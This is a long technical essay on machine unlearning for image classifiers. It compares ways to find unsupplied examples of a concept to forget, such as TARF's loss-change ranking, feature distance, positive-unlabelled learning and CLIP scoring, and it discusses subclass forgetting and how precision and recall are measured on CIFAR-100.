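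The example command that Zhu and colleagues published with their code is inconclusive. It sets ten epochs and k = 0.02 but has no option named after either switching time. It also sets "no-l1-epochs" to 2. If this option counts the final epochs without ascent, the command is consistent with the formula. Anyone repeating the work should measure the scores after several lengths of ascent to check that the ranking stays the same.

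### Where the score can mislead

Because the score is an absolute value, a fall in loss counts the same as an equal rise. In the two-weight example, the loss on an image with the gradient (−0.9, 0.1) would fall by 0.09. The ascent would have made the model better at this image, yet the image would rank above image A, whose loss rose by 0.08.

This isn't always a mistake. The woman in the last-layer example is hidden data, and the loss on her image may fall because the model partly confused her with a girl. But the model might also confuse a chimpanzee with a girl, and the score would treat both images alike. An engineer can easily record whether each loss rose or fell, then look at the two groups separately.

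The size of the gradient matters too. When a model has learned an image well, its loss on that image is close to zero and the gradient is usually small. An image with the gradient (0.05, 0) points in the same direction as the given examples, but its loss would rise by only 0.005, half as much as for image B. A clear, typical photograph of a baby could therefore score lower than a confusing photograph of a lamp. Dividing each change in loss by the length of the image's gradient would correct for this, but would require the 49,000 separate gradients that the method avoids computing. Averaging over a class helps because most classes contain both easy and difficult images.

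A more basic problem is that examples with similar features don't always belong to the same concept. Zhu and colleagues assume that the hidden examples resemble the given ones, and acknowledge that this fails for some CIFAR-100 superclasses, such as "aquatic mammals" and "fish". They also leave open how to handle spurious correlations when the given examples are unrepresentative. If most of the supplied photographs of children were taken in gardens, for instance, the ascent might damage the model's recognition of flowers as well as people.

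### Evidence from other studies

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the same effect as an unwanted result of unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, they observe that unlearning can affect retained examples closely related to the forgotten ones, particularly when they share features or have similar meanings.

Dolgova and Stich (2026) tested this in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They made a model unlearn the digit 9, using gradient ascent in one test and random labels in another, and compared its accuracy on the other digits with a retrained model's. In both tests, digits whose features were closer to those of 9 lost more accuracy.

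This supports the idea behind TARF's ranking but also shows the danger of using it. None of the other nine digits was part of the request. If an engineer had mistakenly believed that the request covered two more digits, the search would have wrongly returned two.

Dolgova and Stich also prove a version of the effect for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. They remove one data point, x_f, by gradient ascent and compare the result with retraining. On a retained point x_q, the expected extra squared error is

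⟨x_q, x_f⟩² × c × σ²

plus a remainder that shrinks as the number of data points grows. Here ⟨x_q, x_f⟩ is the inner product of the two points' features, σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, and c doesn't depend on x_q. The proof assumes that the features and noise are normally distributed and that there are more data points than features.

The error on a single point can rise or fall, depending on the noise in the two points. On average these first-order changes nearly cancel, leaving a squared term that is never negative. This is a good reason to average over many images, as the class-wise search does. It also gives some support for taking the absolute value in the image-wise score, because in this setting a large fall can be as much a sign of overlap as a large rise.

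They also show, in a simplified model of unlearning with random labels, that further training on the whole retain set can restore agreement with the retrained model on the retained training points, even if new points nearby are still affected. The search scores training points, so the engineer should take the second measurement before this further training begins. TARF does this by running the ascent alone at first.

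In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026) used photographs, sketches, clip art and paintings from 26 classes of DomainNet, a large image collection. They trained a model that gives each image-label pair a score, called its energy, and predicts the label with the lowest energy. Then they made the model forget the sketches of one class and measured how much accuracy it lost on the other 25. They used DINOv2, an image model, to measure how similar each class was to the forgotten one.

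| Class forgotten | Most similar other class | Similarity | Accuracy lost on that class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiger | Lion | 0.55 | 75% |
| Scissors | Pliers | 0.78 | 46% |
| Lion | Tiger | 0.56 | 9% |

The first and last rows have almost the same similarity but very different losses, so similarity alone doesn't predict how far forgetting spreads. Ahmed and colleagues' figures for "lion" contradict their claim that the most similar class is always the most affected. Average accuracy on the retained classes fell by 15 points, from 95.9 to 80.9 percent, while "tiger", the most similar class, lost only 9 percent. A search based on lost accuracy would have ranked at least one other class above "tiger".

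These experiments also included a term that spreads forgetting to images that DINOv2 rates as similar. For "tiger", the correlation between similarity and lost accuracy was 0.76 with this term and 0.63 without it, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. TARF has no such term, so the lower figure is the relevant one. Even with the term, most of the correlation came from "lion" alone. Without the term, the rank correlation, which gives less weight to one extreme class, was only 0.36. That might be enough to find one hidden class, but the "people" request has three.

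Forgetting spread much more strongly within a single class. Ahmed and colleagues also applied plain gradient ascent to the tiger sketches, and the model then failed on every tiger in the photographs, clip art and paintings, while average accuracy on the other classes was still 85.3 percent. The same happened with lions and scissors, although accuracy on the other classes fell more. The affected images had the same label as the sketches, so this resembles data mismatch. It also fits the last-layer calculation, in which a shared label makes the losses rise together.

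When Ahmed and colleagues turned off the spreading term and made a CIFAR-10 model forget one class at a time, the other nine classes kept 98.5 percent of their accuracy on average. Forgetting "cat" raised their average accuracy from 71.0 to 72.5 percent. An average over nine classes could hide a large drop in one of them, but the method also includes a term that keeps the model's outputs on retained images close to their original values. This protection is useful in a finished unlearning method, but during the search it could suppress the changes that TARF measures.

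## Finding hidden examples by features, names and text

TARF has to damage the model before it can rank anything, and a person still has to specify how many classes to select. Other methods look for the same examples without changing the model's weights, and the one that takes the least work is reading the class names.

### Reading the class names

The engineer reads the 98 remaining class names and marks those that belong to the concept. For "people", this takes about a minute and finds "baby", "man" and "woman". Those three classes contain all 1,500 hidden examples and no unrelated ones. The engineer doesn't need to know the number of hidden classes in advance. A language model can do this for a collection with thousands of classes.

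Names also work for "fish" and "aquatic mammals", two groups that are hard to find with the loss-change score. A reader can tell from the names "ray", "shark" and "trout" that all three are fish, however different the photographs look.

Mistakes come from ambiguous names and vague concepts. "Mouse" could mean a computer accessory, especially in a list that also contains "computer keyboard", but looking at the images would show which is meant. Vagueness is harder to fix. The CIFAR-100 group "medium-sized mammals" consists of foxes, porcupines, possums, raccoons and skunks. Many people would add beavers and otters, which CIFAR-100 puts under "aquatic mammals".

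This sets a high bar for any costlier search. The class-wise version of TARF selects whole classes, so its best possible result on the "people" request is the same three classes that anyone could pick from the list. A costlier method is worth having in these situations:

- The requester supplies examples but no name.
- The class names are codes or numbers.
- The concept cuts across classes, as "people wearing hats" does.
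- Some of the images have the wrong label.

A model that reads both images and text can help when the name is missing. *ICED* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to describe every image in the forget set, then merges duplicate phrases and keeps the frequent ones. It starts from a complete forget set and uses the phrases for unlearning, but an engineer could apply the same step to the given examples and show the requester the list. For boys and girls, the list might include "child" and "person", and the requester would still have to choose between them.

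### Ranking by distance in a feature space

An image classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, before it chooses a label. A ResNet-18 produces 512 of them. Images that the network treats as similar tend to have similar features, so the engineer can search by distance:

1. Run all 50,000 training images through the network and store their features.
2. Average the features of the given examples to find their centre.
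3. Measure the distance from each remaining image to that centre.
4. Select the closest images, or the classes with the smallest average distance.

This takes one forward pass per image, while the loss-change score takes two passes and a period of ascent. Zhu and colleagues calculated these distances for whole classes in the preprint, to support their assumption that hidden examples lie closer to the given ones than the rest of the data. They also define the loss-change score as an indicator of this distance, but they don't explain why they don't rank by the distance itself. The loss change might contain extra information about which weights the images share, but only a comparison could show whether that improves the ranking.

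A single centre can be misleading. A model with 100 classes has learned to separate boys from girls, so their features may form two groups with the centre in the empty space between them. For example, if there are only two features, with the boys at (0, 0) and the girls at (4, 0), the centre is (2, 0).

| Image | Features | Distance to the centre | Distance to the nearer group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
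| Baby | (0, 1) | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Lamp | (2, 1.5) | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Ranking by distance to the centre puts the lamp first, but the baby comes first if we use distance to the nearer group. Measuring distance to the nearer group takes almost no extra computation, so it is the safer default.

How well this works also depends on which network supplies the features. Training a classifier on 20 superclasses rewards it for grouping all people together, but training on 100 separate labels does not directly reward it for keeping girls close to women. The model's own features should therefore work better for data mismatch than for target mismatch, as the loss-change score does. A separate encoder such as DINOv2 avoids this problem because it did not learn from these labels, but it may work less well on CIFAR-100 than on ordinary photographs because the images are only 32 pixels wide.

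No single cut-off will suit every concept. Suppose an encoder gives scissors and pliers a higher similarity score than tigers and lions. A cut-off low enough to find lions for a "big cats" request would also add pliers to a request for scissors. Unrepresentative backgrounds can also distort this ranking, because distance depends on everything visible in the image.

### Positive-unlabelled learning

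A distance weights every feature equally. Positive-unlabelled learning instead trains a classifier, using the given examples as positives, to learn which features matter. Its methods apply to the search because whether an image belongs to the target set is a yes-or-no question, although in the preprint Zhu and colleagues set their work apart from this field on the grounds that it deals with yes-or-no classification. The difficulty is how the requester chose the examples.

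Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, explain that most methods assume the positives are "selected completely at random". Every positive example then has the same chance c of being among the given ones. For any image x, this means that

Pr(x is a given example) = c × Pr(x is a positive)

The engineer can train an ordinary classifier to distinguish the examples the requester supplied from the remaining ones, and its scores will rank the images by how likely they are to show the target concept. If the requester had supplied a random 40 percent of all images of people, an image with a 90 percent chance of showing a person would score 0.36 and one with a 10 percent chance would score 0.04.

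The "people" request completely violates this assumption. The 1,000 given images are 40 percent of the 2,500 people, but the chance of selection was 100 percent for boys and girls and zero for everyone else. A perfect classifier would give a man a score of zero, the same as a lamp. Bekker and Davis note that a method can correct for biased selection if the bias is known. The usual correction gives more weight to the kinds of example that the requester rarely supplied, but it can't make up for the missing men because there are no examples of them to weight.

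*Automated Machine Learning for Positive-Unlabelled Learning* (2024) describes the **two-step method** as the most popular approach. The first step finds reliable negatives, which are unlabelled examples that almost certainly don't belong to the concept. Bekker and Davis describe one rule that selects unlabelled examples scoring lower than every given example. The second step trains a new classifier on the given examples and the reliable negatives. The engineer can then apply this classifier to the other images.

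If the only positives are images of boys and girls, many images of men and women might score lower than every given image. The first step would then select them as reliable negatives, and the second would train the classifier to reject them. *Positive Unlabeled Learning by Latent Group Aware Meta Disambiguation* (2024) warns that imprecise selection can lead to confirmation bias and accumulated error. Here, the errors would affect the images the search is meant to find.

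**The class-prior method.** The class prior is the share of positives in the data. Let π be their share of the remaining data, which for "people" is 1,500 out of 49,000, or 3.1 percent. The method first treats every remaining image as a negative, then subtracts the part of the loss that comes from the hidden positives:

(1 − π) × L_N = L_U − π × L_P

L_N, L_U and L_P are the average losses from calling an image negative, over the true negatives, the remaining data and the positives respectively. The engineer can't calculate L_P on the hidden examples, so the method uses the given examples instead. If the given examples are boys and girls, the method subtracts the wrong loss, and the classifier is still penalised for recognising a man.

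The engineer also has to find the prior. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that the data alone can't determine it, because a small class with most of its members supplied looks the same as a large class with few supplied. The four possible meanings of "boy" and "girl" illustrate this.

| Possible concept | Share of all training data | Share of the concept supplied | Product |
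| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boys and girls | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| Children | 3% | 67% | 2% |
| People | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Mammals | 30% | 6.7% | 2% |

The engineer sees only the last column. Extra assumptions, such as that positives and negatives don't overlap, can make the prior identifiable. An estimator can then measure how much of the remaining data matches the given examples. But no boys or girls remain in that data, so the estimate would probably be close to zero.

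#### Results on CIFAR-100

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, tested a range of these methods on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and 1,000 positives. They split the classes into positive and negative groups and sampled from the whole positive group, so the test is much easier in this respect than the "people" request. The table gives accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall and is 100 when both are perfect.

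| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat all unlabelled images as negative | 50.36 | 1.86 |
| nnPU, a class-prior method | 72.00 | 74.93 |
| NcPU, Zhao and colleagues' method | 88.28 | 88.14 |
| Ordinary training with all the labels | 89.65 | 89.78 |

In the first row, the network learned too well which examples were given, so it rejected nearly all the other positives, even though the given ones were a fair sample.

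NcPU needs no estimate of the prior and comes close to full supervision, with a precision of 89.12 percent and a recall of 87.27 percent, but, judging by the accuracies, about half the test images were positive. At the same error rates, a search through the 49,000 remaining images would find about 1,310 of the 1,500 hidden examples and about 5,060 wrong ones, a precision of about 21 percent. "People" may be easier to learn than an arbitrary half of CIFAR-100, but a rare concept still needs a much lower false-alarm rate.

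NcPU also takes a lot of compute. Zhao and colleagues report promising performance on CIFAR-10 at the 400th epoch, while TARF's entire unlearning process takes ten epochs. A search that long could take more compute than retraining the model. Training a small classifier on stored features would take far less, though its results would still depend on how the requester chose the examples.

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) shows that learning is possible even from completely unrepresentative positives. Its methods need two unlabelled collections, one from the source of the given examples and one from the data of interest, with the same kinds of negatives in both. For "people", the first collection would have to contain boys, girls and ordinary non-people, but no men, women or babies. To assemble it from the training data, an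 engineer would first have to find the men, women and babies in order to exclude them, which is the original problem.

### Scoring images against a text description

If the requester can name the concept, the engineer can search for it by text instead of relying on two unrepresentative classes. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, turns both into vectors in the same space, where an image lies close to text that describes it. The engineer can therefore write "a photo of a person" and rank the training images by how well they match it.

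George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, use a score of this kind to make an image generator forget a concept. They write several short descriptions, such as "Pikachu" and "a photo of Pikachu", and average the image's similarity to them:

s(x) = (1/M) × Σ cos(image vector of x, text vector of description i)

Here M is the number of descriptions, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Images that score below a threshold receive no penalty.

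George and colleagues score images that the model generates during unlearning. Applying the same formula to the 49,000 remaining training images would take one pass through CLIP, but the threshold would need to be more precise. TILDE's penalty starts at zero and grows gradually above the threshold, so an image just over it is barely affected, whereas a search would move that image from one side of the data split to the other.

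An engineer could use the given examples to set the threshold, for instance at a score that 95 percent of the boys and girls exceed. Another option, which needs no threshold, is to compare each image with several descriptions. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) assigns each image to the class whose text is most similar, and the same method could choose between "a photo of a person" and "a photo of an animal". *CLIPErase* (2024) retrieves a fixed number of the best matches for a text query, so an engineer using it would again have to know how many images to expect. Both papers use these methods to test whether CLIP has forgotten something, not to decide what it should forget.

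*ICED* comes closer, because Lin and colleagues score training images. They express each image's CLIP vector as a combination of text concepts with non-negative weights. A photograph of a cyclist might have one weight for "bicycle" and another for "person". This method could find people inside the "bicycle" class, which class names cannot do, if it were applied to the remaining data, but Lin and colleagues apply it only to images they have already decided to forget.

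Lin and colleagues also adjust for two weaknesses of raw CLIP scores. They subtract the average of each kind of vector before comparing images with text, because image and text vectors tend to occupy different regions of the space. They also treat CIFAR-10 as unlike CLIP's training data and enlarge its images to 224 pixels across. CIFAR-100 images are the same size and would need the same treatment. Text scoring is also limited for requests about private individuals, since CLIP is unlikely to know from their names what they look like.

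### Training-data attribution

Attribution traces something the model does back to the training data that caused it. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) defines a group's influence as the change in the model's behaviour when that group is absent from training. Measuring this exactly requires retraining a model for each group. *GUDA* approximates each retrained model by unlearning the group from the full model, which was about 100 times faster on CIFAR-10.

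For the "people" request, an engineer could unlearn each of the 98 remaining classes one at a time and check which removal most affects the model's performance on boys and girls. This reverses TARF's search, which unlearns boys and girls and measures the effect on the remaining data. For a single small step of gradient ascent, both searches depend on the same inner product of gradients, so 98 runs may add little to what one TARF run provides. Murata and colleagues also mention an earlier attribution method that unlearns one generated image and ranks training images by their loss, which is very close to the image-wise loss-change score.

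A more serious problem is that an image's influence doesn't determine whether it belongs to the concept. An image can belong and have almost no influence, because hundreds of similar images have the same effect on the model. Even whole classes can be redundant. The retrained 20-superclass model, for example, still recognised most boys and girls as people. Conversely, chimpanzee photographs might strongly influence how the model recognises people, because they help it learn where the category ends.

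A forgetting request covers every example of a concept, whether or not it influenced the model. For a request to forget people, the reference model is therefore retrained without any images of people but with the images of chimpanzees. Murata and colleagues found that their attribution method identified the most influential group more reliably than average CLIP similarity did. This is good evidence that the method finds influential groups, but it doesn't show that attribution is a better way to find people. CLIP similarity measures association, which may be closer to what the requester means. Their experiments also used image generators and groups defined in advance, so they did not test a search for an unlabelled concept.

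Attribution makes more sense as a check after the search is finished. If the unlearned model still recognises people, attribution could help the engineer find which remaining images are responsible.

### What the requester has to supply

| Method | Needed from the requester | Main cost | Typical mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class names | A name for the concept | Reading a list | Misses people inside other classes |
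| Feature distance | Representative examples and a cut-off | One pass through a network | Selects lookalikes and similar backgrounds |
| Positive-unlabelled learning | A random sample of the whole concept; often its share of the data | Training a classifier | Rejects kinds of example that the requester didn't supply |
| Text-image scoring | A description and a cut-off | One pass through CLIP | Misjudges small images and concepts that are hard to describe |
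| Attribution | A behaviour to trace, and usually candidate groups | Many unlearning runs or gradient calculations | Confuses influence with membership |

No published test appears to compare these five methods on CIFAR-100, either with each other or with the loss-change score. The preprint compares TARF with other unlearning methods, but these treat the given examples as the complete forget set and don't search for others. TARF's large advantage on the "people" request therefore shows that searching is better than not searching. An engineer who read the class names and fine-tuned on the other 95 classes might have done just as well.

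## When the target is narrower than the label

A request can also be narrower than the labels. Suppose the model has only the 20 superclass labels, and the requester wants it to forget boys and girls but keep babies, men and women. Selecting every image labeled "people" finds all 1,000 images of boys and girls (100 percent recall), but it also selects 1,500 images that the requester wants to keep, so precision is only 40 percent.

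This is the case that Zhu and colleagues call model mismatch, in which the requester has already supplied every boy and girl.

Researchers ran tests of this kind before the term existed. In one, they made a model that used CIFAR-100's 20 superclass labels forget "rocket", which the dataset groups with lawn-mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors. Cheng and colleagues point out that work on subclass forgetting often reports accuracy averaged over the whole retain set, which can hide damage to the classes most like the forgotten one.

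### Why zero accuracy is the wrong aim

The retrained reference still classifies 88.22 percent of the boys and girls as people, so a well-unlearned model should misclassify only about one in eight of these images. The reference had trained on none of them, yet the membership inference attack classified only 25.78 percent as never trained on, so a well-unlearned model should not score 100 on that measure either.

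A method can easily do worse here than no unlearning. Suppose an untouched model labels every boy and girl correctly, the attack classifies all of them as training images, and the other two measures match the reference. The model's Gap would be (11.78 + 0 + 0 + 25.78) / 4 = 9.39 points, compared with about 39 for gradient ascent.

Zero accuracy also makes little sense with these labels. The model has no "boy" output to remove, so if it stops classifying a boy as a person, it has to label him as something else, such as a tree. A model that recognised men and babies but misclassified nearly every boy would also reveal what someone had removed.

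Zero can still be the right aim if the requester wants to suppress an output, regardless of what a retrained model would do. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, point out that language model researchers use “unlearning” for both suppressing outputs and matching a retrained model, although the two goals need different metrics. An engineer has to decide which goal applies before comparing methods, because the best method for one may work poorly for the other.

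Without retraining, the engineer also won't know the correct accuracy. The original model's accuracy on new images of the same kind can be far from it. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the original model classified 90 percent of new "aquarium fish" images as fish. A model retrained without the aquarium fish images classified only 38.40 percent of those left-out images as fish. This figure is much lower than the 88.22 percent for boys, probably because boys look more like other people than aquarium fish look like sharks and rays.

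### How forgetting spreads within a label

Training a model to give all people the same label does little to make it distinguish boys from men. In their ICLR slides, Zhu and colleagues describe the features of the two groups as closely entangled, so that unlearning one unavoidably affects the other. The shared label worsens the problem by making the losses rise together in the last layer.

In the preprint, gradient ascent on the boys and girls left the model recognising only about 5 percent of the babies, men and women. Its accuracy on the retain set was still 94.83 percent, compared with 98.58 percent for the reference. Those three classes make up only 3 percent of the retain set, so losing them completely would lower the average by only about three points.

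TARF counters the spread by combining gradient ascent on the target with ordinary gradient descent on the rest. To see why this can work, suppose a model has two weights. The first affects everyone, and the second affects only boys and girls. The gradient is (1, 0.5) for boys and girls and (1, 0) for other people.

| Step of size 0.1 | Change in weights | Change in loss, boys and girls | Change in loss, other people |
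| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascent alone | (0.1, 0.05) | +0.125 | +0.10 |
| Ascent and descent together | (0, 0.05) | +0.025 | 0 |

The two updates cancel on the shared weight, so only the second weight changes. Forgetting is five times slower, but it no longer harms the other people. If the second weight didn't exist, the updates would cancel completely and the model would forget nothing.

Because the aim is 88 percent rather than zero, TARF reduces the strength of the ascent over time. Zhu and colleagues compared falling, constant and rising strengths on two model-mismatch tasks, and the falling strength came closest to the reference on the forgotten images. TARF's last phase consists only of ordinary training. In the ICLR version, Zhu and colleagues found that stopping before this phase left too large a difference in accuracy between the forgotten and the kept subclasses.

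Data mismatch involves the same model and supplied images, so TARF's first phase produces the same ranking in both cases, presumably with babies, men and women near the top. The engineer therefore has to decide whether TARF should leave those images out of training, as in data mismatch, or keep them in, as here. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues also set the initial ascent strength differently, using 0.5 for model mismatch and 0.05 for the other cases, including data mismatch.

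### Results for boys and girls

These figures are the preprint's averages over repeated runs. They are in percent, except for the Gap, which is in points. "Random labels" means fine-tuning the model on the boys and girls with randomly chosen labels.

| Model | Accuracy on boys and girls | Accuracy on retain set | Accuracy on test images | Membership inference | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
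| Retrained reference | 88.22 | 98.58 | 78.50 | 25.78 | – |
| TARF | 84.78 | 97.19 | 80.02 | 28.89 | 2.37 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.45 | 95.91 | 79.74 | 11.56 | 6.34 |
| Random labels | 87.11 | 96.27 | 80.00 | 97.95 | 20.75 |
| Gradient ascent | 8.06 | 94.98 | 77.09 | 97.34 | 39.18 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 13.64 | 12.75 | 99.45 | 78.14 |

Fine-tuning is only about three points better than an untouched model's 9.39. Random labels come closest to the reference on accuracy for boys and girls, but the membership attack gives a completely different result. The attack uses the model's confidence, so the model trained with random labels probably still gives the right answer, but with much less confidence than the reference.

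SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and differ from them on the forget set. In the preprint, the resulting model got only 13.64 percent of the retain set right, compared with the 5 percent expected from guessing among 20 labels. Bad settings are a more likely explanation than a weakness in the method, because SCRUB had the smallest Gap of any method when the 100-class model had to forget the same boys and girls.

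The ICLR version supports this. In it, Zhu and colleagues report the following Gaps for model mismatch, where the CIFAR-10 task is to forget automobiles in a model that gives them the same label as trucks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, automobiles | CIFAR-100, boys and girls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TARF | 2.90 | 1.21 |
| SCRUB | 3.61 | 2.45 |
| SalUn | 43.69 | 25.15 |
| Gradient ascent | 45.68 | 39.68 |

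SCRUB's Gap on CIFAR-100 fell from 78.14 in the preprint to 2.45 in the newer results. The figures for gradient ascent and SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most for the forgotten data, are the same as in the preprint's main table. Comparisons of TARF with SCRUB on this task should use the newer figures rather than the large lead for TARF reported in the preprint.

Even TARF's remaining lead may be mostly chance. The preprint's averages and standard deviations fit two runs per method, which would put TARF's two Gaps at about 1.22 and 3.52. The ICLR figure of 1.21 matches the better run. Their average, 2.37, is almost the same as SCRUB's 2.45. Similar scores wouldn't be surprising, because there are no hidden examples to find here, and both methods push the model away from the target while training it on the rest.

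In the ICLR version, Zhu and colleagues also score the superclass's forgotten and kept subclasses separately. The Gap on CIFAR-100 is then 1.36 for TARF, 2.65 for SCRUB and 47.38 for gradient ascent. Gradient ascent's Gap increases, which fits its collapse on babies, men and women. The Gaps for TARF and SCRUB hardly change, so neither method seems to have achieved its small overall Gap by harming performance on the kept subclasses.

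Network design affects the result too. In another set of preprint experiments, TARF had a Gap of 4.87 with VGG-19, 2.89 with ResNet-18 and 2.11 with a WideResNet. Zhu and colleagues suggest that entangled features are harder to separate in smaller networks. However, VGG-19 has more weights than ResNet-18, so size alone can't explain the order.

One of the preprint's extra tasks also requires a search within the label. The requester supplies one class, and the target is broader but still inside the same superclass. TARF had a Gap of 1.11, compared with 3.72 for fine-tuning. TARF's Gap averaged 2.37 with complete examples, which should be an easier task, so the difference is probably also run-to-run variation. Accuracy is weak evidence of whether the search succeeded. Even if TARF had missed the hidden class and kept training on it, its accuracy on that class could exceed the reference's figure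 for the whole target by at most about 12 points.

### Forgetting aquarium fish but keeping other fish

Cheng and colleagues designed a method to protect examples that resemble the forgotten ones. In their main test, a ResNet-18 trained with the 20 superclass labels has to forget "aquarium fish". They divide the retain set into an adjacent part, the 2,000 images of flatfish, rays, sharks and trout, and a remote part, the 47,500 images outside "fish". Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they aim for the lowest possible accuracy on the forgotten images.

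The first stage raises the loss on aquarium fish while holding the average loss on the remote images at its original value. It minimises

−L_f + λ (L_rem − L_rem,0) + (μ/2) (L_rem − L_rem,0)²

L_f and L_rem are the average losses on the forgotten and remote images, and L_rem,0 is the remote loss before unlearning. The multiplier λ grows when the remote loss is too high and shrinks when it is too low, so nobody has to choose a fixed balance between the two goals. The constant μ penalises large departures in either direction.

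This stage deliberately leaves the other fish unprotected. Afterwards the model recognised none of the aquarium fish in its training data and only 0.10 percent of the other fish. Protecting all the retained images from the start left accuracy at 7.13 percent on aquarium fish and 98.30 percent on the other fish in the training data.

The second stage repairs the damage to the other fish. It takes the gradient of their loss, removes the parts that would change the loss on the forgotten or remote images, and moves the weights in the opposite direction to what is left. In the two-weight example, removing the part of (1, 0) that lies along (1, 0.5) leaves (0.2, −0.4). Subtracting 0.1 times this vector from the weights lowers the loss on the other people by 0.02 and leaves the loss on boys and girls unchanged.

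Keeping the average loss unchanged isn't enough, however. Suppose ten forgotten images each have a loss of 6. If five fall to 0 and five rise to 12, the average is still 6, but the model recognises half of them again. Cheng and colleagues saw this happen, so they also penalise changes in the whole distribution of losses. They sort the losses before and after, pair them in order, and compute

W₂ = √( (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

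Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the paired losses, and N is the number of images. In the example, W₂ is 6 although the average hasn't changed.

The table gives accuracy in percent for the finished method and several others. Munba treats forgetting and retention as two players in a bargaining game, and DELETE separates the two goals in its training loss.

| Model | Aquarium fish, training images | Other fish, training images | Other fish, test images |
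| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 99.99 | 100.00 | 80.00 |
| Retrained | 38.40 | 99.98 | 83.92 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 0.00 | 98.17 | 78.17 |
| Munba | 33.80 | 92.17 | 69.75 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.67 | 99.47 | 77.83 |
| SCRUB | 4.47 | 58.65 | 54.75 |
| DELETE | 0.00 | 3.57 | 2.83 |

Cheng and colleagues' method is clearly the best of these if the goal is suppression. DELETE suppresses aquarium fish just as completely but destroys the model's recognition of other fish. Cheng and colleagues' method compares much less favourably when the goal is to match the retrained model. It differs from that model by 38 points on aquarium fish, while Munba differs by less than 5, though Munba does more damage to the other fish.

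The W₂ penalty shows the same conflict, because it helps with suppression but moves the model away from the retrained model. Without the penalty, accuracy was 18.87 percent on the aquarium fish in the training data and 87.00 percent on test images of other fish. Both figures are closer to the retrained model's than the full method's are.

SCRUB's result also depends heavily on the network. With a vision transformer instead of the ResNet-18, the model after SCRUB recognised only 1.93 percent of the aquarium fish in the training data and kept 99.98 percent accuracy on the other fish.

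The two goals can also coincide when bad labels caused the unwanted behaviour, because removing their influence also suppresses it. Cheng and colleagues trained a language model on toxic sentences about LGBTQ people that they had deliberately labelled as normal, then made it forget them. Their method reduced the model's agreement with the false labels to 11.95 percent, compared with 8.58 percent for retraining without those sentences.

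The method protected the kept images less well on a collection of celebrity faces. The target was a group within one class, and the kept faces in that class differed from it only in age or glasses. The method lowered accuracy on new images of the target group from 81.37 to 25.48 percent, but accuracy on new images of the kept faces also fell, from 89.93 to 75.05 percent.

### Choosing which examples to protect

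The method needs a list of adjacent examples, which an engineer might get wrong. Cheng and colleagues tested two kinds of error on the fish task:

- They added a random 20 percent of the remote images to the adjacent group. That is 9,500 unrelated images alongside 2,000 fish, for a precision of 17 percent. Accuracy on test images of other fish was 81.37 percent, slightly higher than with the correct list.
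- They moved a random 20 percent of the other fish to the remote group, so recall fell to 80 percent. Accuracy on the other fish fell from 98.17 to 93.93 percent on training images, and from 78.17 to 77.32 percent on test images.

In both tests, accuracy stayed at zero on the aquarium fish in the training data and below 6 percent on new ones. So it seems safer to protect too many examples than too few. But the errors were random, so some images of every kind of fish stayed in the adjacent group. A real search might miss all the rays, leaving none in that group for the method to repair.

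They also built the list without using the superclass labels. For each aquarium fish image, they found the 20 retained images with the most similar features, then counted how often each retained image appeared in these lists. The 10 percent that appeared most often became the adjacent group, and overall performance was comparable to that with the correct list. This group had 4,950 images, but only 2,000 of the retained images were fish, so at least 2,950 of the protected images could not have been fish.

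## Measuring precision and recall on CIFAR-100

Even when researchers use the coarse labels as ground truth, the same search can score from 67 to 98 percent, depending on what they count.

### Scoring a selection of classes

Suppose the requester supplies "boy" and "girl", and the search returns "baby", "woman" and "chimpanzee". The first two results are among the three hidden classes, and "chimpanzee" is wrong.

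| Score | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision, hidden classes only | 2 correct out of 3 selected | 67% |
| Recall, hidden classes only | 2 found out of 3 hidden | 67% |
| Precision and recall, counting the given classes | 4 out of 5 | 80% |
| Plain accuracy over the remaining classes | 96 out of 98 | 98% |

Suppose a useless search returns "lamp", "rocket" and "whale". Its plain accuracy is still 94 percent, because it correctly leaves out 92 of the 95 unrelated classes. Counting "boy" and "girl" as successes would give it a score of 40 percent. The score based only on the hidden classes is zero, as it should be.

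Counting the given classes inflates recall more when the requester has supplied more of the concept. If the requester supplied four of the five classes and the search missed the fifth, recall would be 80 percent even though the search found nothing new.

Precision and recall are equal in the first example because the search selected three classes and three were hidden. Precision divides the number of correct selections by the number of classes selected, and recall divides it by the number hidden. TARF must be given the number of hidden classes, so the two scores are always equal in its class-wise results on target mismatch, and reporting both would add no information.

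The score for the "people" request can then only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. Random selection would average about 3 percent, so even 67 percent would be well above chance, but one request is a coarse test. CIFAR-100 allows 200 requests, because each of its 20 superclasses has ten possible pairs of given classes. Together, these requests provide 600 chances to find a hidden class.

A fixed cut-off also hides near misses. The score is 67 percent whether "man" ranks fourth or sixtieth. An engineer who shows the requester the ten most changed classes would recover "man" if it ranked fourth but not if it ranked sixtieth, so it would help to report the rank of each hidden class as well.

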